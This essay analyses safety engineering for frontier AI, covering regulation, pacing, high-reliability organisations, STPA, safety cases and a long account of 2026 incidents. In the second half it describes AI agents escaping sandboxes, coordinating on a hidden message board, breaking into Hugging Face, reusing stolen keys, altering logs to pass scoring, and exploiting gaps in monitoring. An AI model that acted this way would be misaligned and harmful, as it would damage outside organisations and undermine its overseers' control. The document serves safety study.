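Regulators can save time by setting a goal instead of writing detailed instructions. Rasmussen describes an American rule that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards and leaves the details to them. Such a rule can cover a new machine on the day it arrives. Critics consider these rules too loose and hard to enforce, so regulators have made companies document how they comply. Regulators then need enough expertise to judge the documents.

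Organisations could also review a safeguard each time a capability doubles. That would mean three reviews a year if the capability doubled every four months, and six if it doubled every two. Eventually the reviewers, like the programmers, would have more to check in the same number of hours. People who have to follow the new rules also need time to learn them, as hospitals found early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

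### Growing more slowly

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower growth in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies should pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

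This is more consistent with Anthropic's February revision than it may seem. If stopping alone is pointless because competitors would continue, it makes sense to ask them to slow down together. But the proposal depends on an agreement that any major developer could refuse. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Individual companies paused some of their work in 2026, but a pause at one company does not determine how fast the industry moves.

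Slower growth also delays benefits. Patients may wait longer for a treatment that a model could have helped to find a year earlier, and a country that slows down may worry about falling behind a military rival. Supporters of slower growth can reply that losing control would be worse. Nobody can settle that argument with doubling times, because they provide little information about either the benefits or the harm.

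NASA offers a precedent for matching growth to capacity. After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission told it to set a flight rate "consistent with its resources". NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reports that several actions in the following year reduced the overall need for shuttle launches. But slowing down was much easier for NASA than it would be for competing companies that had not had such an accident, because NASA was one agency with a small fleet and had just lost a crew.

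Even then, the relief did not last. According to Vaughan, a new commitment to build the International Space Station brought back schedule pressure while budget cuts reduced the safety staff. Further safe flights also revived the belief that flying the shuttle was routine.

Institutions could waste a slowdown in AI in the same way. If developers slowed a capability's growth so that it doubled every eight months instead of every four, but reviewers responded by meeting every two years instead of every year, the capability would still grow eightfold between reviews.

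## Whether good organisation can keep complex systems safe

A slower pace helps only if organisations use the extra time well. Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much safety even a very well-run organisation can achieve.

### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow considered accidents inevitable in interactively complex, tightly coupled systems, however well people run them. One of his reasons was that such systems need both local and central control, which he thought no organisation could provide at once. Failures in a complex system interact in unfamiliar ways, so the people closest to the equipment need freedom to investigate and improvise. A tightly coupled system leaves no time for that, so everyone has to carry out a plan that managers at the centre prepared in advance.

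Suppose a pump fails at a chemical plant while the temperature rises in another building. Under the emergency plan, the technician should start the spare pump immediately, but she suspects that this will raise the temperature further. Following the plan will cause an accident if she is right, but if she is wrong, a pipe may burst while she investigates.

Adding safety equipment is not a simple solution, because each device adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system, and it can encourage people to take risks. NASA launched Challenger partly because it relied on a backup O-ring, which failed along with the main one, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

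### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow considered impossible. They chose an electricity grid operator, air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Researchers came to call such cases high-reliability organisations.

According to *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), carriers worked under the most extreme conditions of the three. Aircraft take off and land on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and weapons. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost all leave within 40 months. Officers plan the next day's flights by arguing with one another, and a superior rarely has to settle the matter by order. During flight operations, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop everything on seeing certain dangers. Sailors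 do not need permission and are not penalised if they turn out to be wrong.

These researchers answer Perrow by arguing that authority can move within an organisation. A carrier keeps its strict hierarchy, but urgent decisions go to whoever is close enough to the problem and knows enough about it. Similarly, fire commanders completely restructure their response when a garage fire turns out to involve hazardous materials, according to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety. The psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later listed deference to expertise among the hallmarks of these organisations, along with a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations.

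Crews also check one another. A landing aircraft catches a cable, and sailors must set four machines to suit its weight. Up to a dozen people may be listening for a wrong setting. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, without a recorded mistake that cost an aircraft. A clean record of that length is compatible with a true error rate of up to about three in a million. Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at roughly one in a million, based on what experienced staff remembered from across the fleet. Nobody recorded the errors that crews corrected in time, so the figures cannot show how much the cross-checks contributed.

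### Weak points on both sides

The high-reliability researchers picked organisations with good safety records and looked for their shared habits, but organisations with bad records may have had the same habits. Leveson and colleagues add that the chosen organisations had unusual advantages, because they understood their technology almost completely, changed it slowly and had few goals that conflicted with safety. In peacetime, for example, an aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the researchers also studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations, that may not represent the whole.

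The sailor's right to halt operations solves less of Perrow's dilemma than it seems to. Low-ranking crew can decide only to abort a landing, which is almost always safe because the sky around a carrier is usually fairly empty. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local judgement therefore works best where stopping is safe or where designers have separated the system's parts. Air traffic control relies on separate sectors and wide spacing, so its record is better evidence that loosening the coupling works than that people can manage tight coupling.

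Perrow's claim has a different weakness, which is that it is hard to refute. He admitted that he might have classified some systems as loosely coupled partly because they had few accidents, which would make the argument circular. The claim that accidents are inevitable also has no time limit. A system with a 0.1% chance of disaster each year is almost certain to have one within 5,000 years, but it has a 95% chance of getting through the next 50 without one. People deciding whether to build it need to know the rate. Perrow's scheme is also a poor guide to accident rates across industries. Commercial aviation, which he rated as complex and tightly coupled, has very few accidents, while mining, which he rated lower on both, has always been dangerous.

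Even detailed evidence can support both sides. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near-misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for pilots to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. Staff discovered the mistake, and a driver stopped the aircraft on the runway.

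Perrow's supporters can point to a safety device that nearly caused a disaster, and his opponents can point to the staff who caught the error in time. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, which could be due to luck or to good defences. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare well-run and badly run organisations that use the same complex, tightly coupled technology, and neither side has offered such a comparison.

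### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both sides wrongly assume that accidents begin with something breaking. Her counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

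Leveson therefore treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. People at every level, from the control room to the regulator, have to keep the system within limits she calls safety constraints. On this view, accidents are not inevitable in any particular industry, because engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled to make each design. They can sometimes remove a hazard altogether, for example by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one. But Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so companies will not always choose them.

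Her method for finding hazards is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes how analysts start with possible losses, draw a diagram of who controls what, and then look for ways control could fail. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't take it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

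Suppose an AI company trains a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep it away from other computers.

| Step | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Name the loss | The model damages another organisation's computers |
| Name the hazard | The model keeps running after finding a way out of the sandbox |
| Draw the control loop | Monitoring software sends alerts to a duty team, which can pause the training |
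| Find an unsafe control action | The team pauses the training too late |
| Find its causes | The alert is late, or the team takes too long to decide |
| Write a requirement | The pause must take effect before the model can do damage |

OpenAI's targets give an idea of realistic delays. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause could therefore come an hour after the first sign of trouble even if the software and the team both met their targets. If the model in the example needed 20 minutes to reach an outside computer, the pause would come 40 minutes too late.

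The company could pause training as soon as an alert arrives and investigate afterwards. This would cut the delay to 30 minutes, which is still 10 minutes too long. Four false alarms a day could also stop training for up to two hours. A better solution might be to hold every outside connection until software has checked it, so that safety no longer depends on how fast the team reacts. STPA can lead a company to this requirement, but it does not estimate how likely an escape is.

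### What STPA has found at AI companies

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. The researchers based the company on public documents from real developers and assumed that it already had monitoring, human review and restricted access.

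One danger found using STPA was that a command to stop the agent could arrive only after the agent had produced harmful output. The signal might reach the safety team late, or the team might recognise the problem in time but be delayed too long by the company's own procedure.

The researchers also examined published safety frameworks for missing responsibilities. The documents covered monitoring and access controls fairly well but did not name who carries out four important actions, including pausing or restricting a model. They named someone with the authority to expand a model's use but nobody with the authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders cannot check.

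The researchers used the third method to look for problems that could develop while everyone works normally. A new model can change the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the old model. Reviewers usually read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Anthropic and OpenAI monitored sessions after they ended, so a warning could arrive when the code was already in use.

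These findings are possibilities to investigate. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data and did not rank the dangers by likelihood or severity. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they accept that other analysts might have produced a different list.

STPA is also far from covering the hardest cases. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to list ways of losing control of an AI system, but covers only a simple control loop. It leaves for later work systems that have several agents, modify themselves or lack a single controller.

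### Causing faults on purpose

A company that decides a pause must take effect within 20 minutes still has to test whether it can do this. One way is *fault injection*, which means deliberately causing a fault to see how equipment and people respond. Netflix made the practice well known with a program that switched off the company's servers at random. Engineers typically predict what will happen, cause the fault in a small part of the system, and stop the test if users suffer more than an agreed amount. A result that differs from their prediction shows them something they had misunderstood. In a *stress test*, they instead increase the load or worsen the conditions until the system fails or reaches a set level.

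The company could test its pause by sending the duty team a realistic alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing the response. It might discover that the person on duty lacks permission to stop the training. A few successful drills would be only modest evidence that the pause works, because even after 20 successes in a row, a true failure rate of up to about 14% would still be plausible. Staff who know that a drill is coming will also do better than they would in a real emergency. Anthropic's testers did not know that a dangerous command was coming, which made that experiment a more realistic test of human reviewers.

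OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company continuously tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a demanding test, but it can reveal only the gaps that current models find, and the next model may find others.

### Arguing that a system is safe

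Test results alone do not show that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Several industries already use safety cases for dangerous systems, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough. The developer has to justify going ahead, so critics do not first have to prove that the system is dangerous.

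For the company in the example, the main claim might be that the training run will not harm outside computers. Two supporting claims could be that the model is unlikely to leave the sandbox and that the duty team would stop it in time if it did. Attacks on the sandbox would provide evidence for the first supporting claim, and drills for the second.

The argument must also combine the claims correctly. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of escaping and the monitoring fails 10% of the time. If the two were independent, the chance of an undetected escape would be 0.1%. But a model clever enough to escape may also be better at avoiding detection. If the monitoring missed half of these models, the chance would be 0.5%.

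People who write a safety case may look mainly for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed key dangers, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

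*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on a Chinese financial news site, describes several defences against wishful thinking in OpenAI's proposal. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If staff discover a flaw that may invalidate the safety case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. OpenAI also wants to track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, because good test results would then be weak evidence of safety.

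The veto would fill the gap Carlucci and colleagues found, where nobody had clear authority to restrict a model. But the leaders who would hold it work for the company that wants the model, as does the author of the dissent report. The proposal would also give auditors enough access to check the argument, which could help if they are independent. By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that they were slowing its releases. This is the company's own account, and slower releases do not prove that the arguments are sound.

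### Which conditions a fast-growing field can meet

The organisations that impressed La Porte and his colleagues had stable technology, decades of experience and a willingness to pay for safety. *System safety* (2018), a blog post on Leveson's work, lists fast technological change and fewer chances to learn from experience among her reasons for wanting a new approach, and AI developers face both problems.

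Carrier aviation went through only a few major changes in about 75 years. OpenAI, by contrast, planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release over safety concerns. AI companies are unlikely to keep their models unchanged for decades, but they could keep some safeguards stable while the models change.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme shows how a narrow goal can help. The programme deals only with keeping water out of submarines and recovering from flooding. Leveson and colleagues reported that in its first 45 years, no submarine was lost because its hull failed to keep water out. An AI company could similarly concentrate on keeping models in training off the live internet, which OpenAI already considers the responsible approach. Engineers can understand a network much better than a large AI model. But isolating the model would not stop staff from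 installing harmful code it had written, so the company would still need other safeguards.

Long personal experience may matter less than it seems. Aircraft carriers replace nearly their whole crew every few years, but long-serving petty officers and constant training preserve what earlier crews learned. Before each deployment, the crew practises for weeks, starting with single aircraft and gradually adding more. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks, Rochlin and colleagues saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment. AI companies could introduce a similar preparation period for each new model, adjusting the monitoring and practising how to pause the model before they give it more access.

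Companies could also learn from one another's near-misses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Even shared experience has limits, because a safeguard that has worked on a hundred weaker models may fail on a stronger one.

It is harder to ensure that an organisation will accept expense and delay for the sake of safety. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and that tighter security has caused significant delays. The company has accepted both so far. But unlike a navy that cancels a flight, a company that cancels a release can lose customers, and Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's cancelled release left Anthropic in a strong position.

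Making a system safe may sometimes take less time and money than managers expect. In a simulation of NASA's space exploration programme, Leveson and colleagues found that rushing development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, mainly because engineers had to redo more work. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. Nobody has shown that AI development works the same way, but companies could test this by recording how much time they lose to late repairs.

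The right to stop work would be one of the easiest conditions to create. Pausing a training run is usually safe, so a company could let any employee do it, just as any sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can halt flights. OpenAI's proposal gives a veto to a few senior leaders, who may be unavailable when a junior engineer notices something odd. Giving everyone this right would lead to more unnecessary pauses, and employees would use it only if, like the sailors, they faced no penalty for being wrong.

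## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that an AI agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet against the company's rules. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant this was. Less than seven weeks after the first signs, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

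This is one of the best documented of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted against outside organisations without being told to. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

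### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without internet access or contact with the others. The agents got out of their sandboxes by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service that supplied them with software.

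On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, these agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code.

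Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to work out the hidden data without solving the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the agents gained nothing from the attack, because the scoring program did not check their method.

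### Two days of action and six weeks of investigation

Hugging Face had contained the attack but did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the incident on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected.

| Event | Date | Time since the first breach |
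|---|---|---|
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face | 11 July | |
| Agents copy private code | 13 July | About 44 hours |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises the alert that leads to the discovery | 19 July | 8 days |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI and METR publish their findings | 26 August | 46 days |

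Hugging Face could contain the attack without knowing who the attacker was, but someone had to identify the attacker before the agents could be stopped at their source. From 13 to 19 July, agents continued to attack OpenAI's own research systems, and the alert of 19 July concerned this later activity. OpenAI connected it to the attack on Hugging Face a day later, when it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

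Understanding what happened took longest because there was so much to read. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

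Another case went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody discovered this until August, and the Australian authorities did not hear of it until 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An agent that only reads data it should not may leave much less evidence than the agent at Hugging Face, which left a trail of damage for the victim to find.

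### Where isolation failed and where it held

OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet and from one another, but both barriers depended on one service. OpenAI had a warning in early July, when heavy use by agents brought that service down. Security staff closed the known routes through the service and rebuilt it. The new version came online early on 6 July, and within 47 hours agents were using it to reach the internet again.

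After the intrusion, OpenAI cut most of the remaining connections but kept some for tasks such as logging and checking identities. On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in the network filtering and used it to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI then had its own agents attack the training environment, and they found flaws in almost every remaining connected service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages, an "offline world" described in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

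Some barriers worked. At Hugging Face, one agent obtained a server's credentials, but their permissions did not let it read more sensitive secrets. Agents also took over a customer's program running on Modal, a cloud company, but did not get from there into Modal's own platform. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, which covered 122 test runs, a software maintainer also acted as a human barrier by refusing an agent's malicious code. This barrier was one of the target's own defences, so it worked even though the agent had already left its test environment.

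### Alerts that people saw and did not act on

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to notice some warning signs and to act on others. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents using a shared service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

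On 5 July, after the outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to the service. They treated this as a security flaw in one piece of software, fixed it and told the supplier. The tests resumed on 7 July. These decisions made some sense for a faulty service, but the people making them did not know that agents had been coordinating since May.

Limits on human attention explain only part of this, because people investigated both alerts. They had no rule for which discoveries must stop a test. OpenAI has since been writing one, and the proposed triggers include unauthorised contact between agents.

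### A shutdown that did not shut down

On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. One agent solved its intended task three minutes before the shutdown began.

By September, detection was much faster. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, TechSpot reports.

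The supervisory delay was therefore about 168 minutes, of which detection and acknowledgement took only 18. OpenAI could find a broken shutdown mechanism sooner by regularly triggering it on a harmless run.

### Repairs that left something behind

Rebuilding the shared service in July erased the message board, much as a restart clears an overloaded server's queue. But some of the later agents ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed, and the tendency to look for a message board remained in the model. Within a day of the tests resuming, agents had worked out another way to leave notes.

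The attack also left behind stolen keys that the agents had stored. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found these keys and used them to regain administrator access. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding the whole cluster of machines. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the research models involved, but six days later it found and shut down one more.

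After the September escape, OpenAI decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. Starting over is expensive, but cleaning the machines would not have changed whatever the model had already learned.

### Pauses as a safe state

A company can use a pause in training as its safe state, because a model that is not running cannot attack anyone. The company can stay paused for as long as it can afford to.

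| | After the July intrusion | After the September escape |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | A model in training reached the internet |
| What stopped | Research use of advanced models that could run code or reach the internet, then two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
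| What continued | Customer products and other research | Work outside those categories |
| What resumed | Smaller runs first, with the largest still on hold in late August | Training and internal use, on 1 October |

The July pause was selective. Fortune (2026) reports that product work continued, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that staff reviewed each paused item before letting it restart. Customers kept their service while research slowed, which is a form of graceful degradation. Anthropic's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into three organisations. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

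People decided on these pauses after something had gone wrong. A reactor shuts down by default when its power fails, but an AI training run normally continues unless somebody or something stops it. OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases would reverse that default for AI training.

Leaving a safe state too early can undo its benefit. OpenAI stopped the tests in early July and restarted them on 7 July, before it understood what the agents had been doing. It had better evidence when it ended the September pause after 11 days, because it had spent that time attacking its own defences. Its agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and communicated when they should have been isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a post in which OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and found no easy route to the internet that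 its monitors would have missed.

Finding many flaws is reassuring only if few remain. One way to estimate how many remain is to have two teams search separately. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the flaws that are easy to spot.

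### Components that look for the gap

An AI agent that meets an obstacle may repeatedly try other approaches. Ordinary components do not search for weaknesses in the safeguards around them. A pump, for example, fails in the same way whether or not it has an alarm.

Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of getting past a barrier. A single agent will almost certainly fail, but among 1,200 agents the chance that at least one succeeds is

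$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%$$

A second, independent barrier of the same strength adds much less protection when agents share what they learn. One agent has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both barriers, so if 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that any of them passes both is about 0.12%. If the first agent to pass one barrier tells the others how, they can all start on the second. The group then has about a 70% chance of passing each barrier, and about a 49% chance of passing both. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the message board mattered so much. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

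Agents can also change between runs. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed the systems around them more as training went on. Some attempts earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. A gap that nobody noticed in training could therefore lead to a habit that appeared later in a test.

Some agents tried to alter the records of their own actions so that the scoring program would accept their answers. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. These two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each investigation compared. Investigators of these incidents have to check whether the agent changed the records, which is usually unnecessary when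 a part fails in an ordinary accident.

Some agents read the board, described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and declined to join. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued after a second agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A safeguard that relies on agents asking permission must also establish who is allowed to give it. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

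### What automated monitors add

No team of people could have read 70,000 messages as the agents posted them. OpenAI now uses several layers of software for this work, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. One layer looks for warning patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then read its reasoning and actions, and other agents can examine the whole transcript and decide whether to alert a person.

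OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. People would have had time to act, even with the delays of 19 July. But OpenAI had already tuned some of its monitoring to behaviour it found when studying the incident. The replay also did not measure how many false alarms the system would raise in an ordinary week.

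The September escape is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance what the model would do and the alert still came within 15 minutes. But it was only one escape by one model, and nobody has reported that the model tried to hide from the monitors.

AI agents may be able to hide some of their actions from monitoring. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

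Much of the monitoring also depends on models writing down what they intend to do. The agents in July wrote very openly about cheating in their reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged in November that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves such intentions out, and it now measures this during training. If developers penalise every plan that a monitor catches, models might learn to cheat less, or to write about it less. Developers would need an independent check on behaviour to tell which had happened.

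### Tests with the safeguards switched off

The best argument against reading too much into these incidents is that several happened in tests where developers had switched off safeguards or set up the test wrongly. In the July tests, OpenAI had removed the filters that block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure everything its models could do. It also was not running the monitors that read agents' reasoning, and had not given the agents the standing instructions it gives its released products.

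These differences seem to matter a great deal. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The July attack is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent in ordinary use will break into another company.

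However, OpenAI ran these comparisons itself and described some as preliminary. A hundredfold reduction may also be too little if a company launches enough agents. If it applied directly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about 7 would still have joined, and one agent was enough to start the message board. Developers will also keep testing new models without some safeguards, because they need to know what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs.

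The September escape fits the argument less well. It happened during training, after OpenAI had tightened its security and with monitoring in place. The harm was slight, since the model only consulted a chatbot. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number came from a review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack, so many of those organisations may not have known about the activity until OpenAI went back through its records. The number does not measure how serious the incidents were, and some of the known ones involved only public data.
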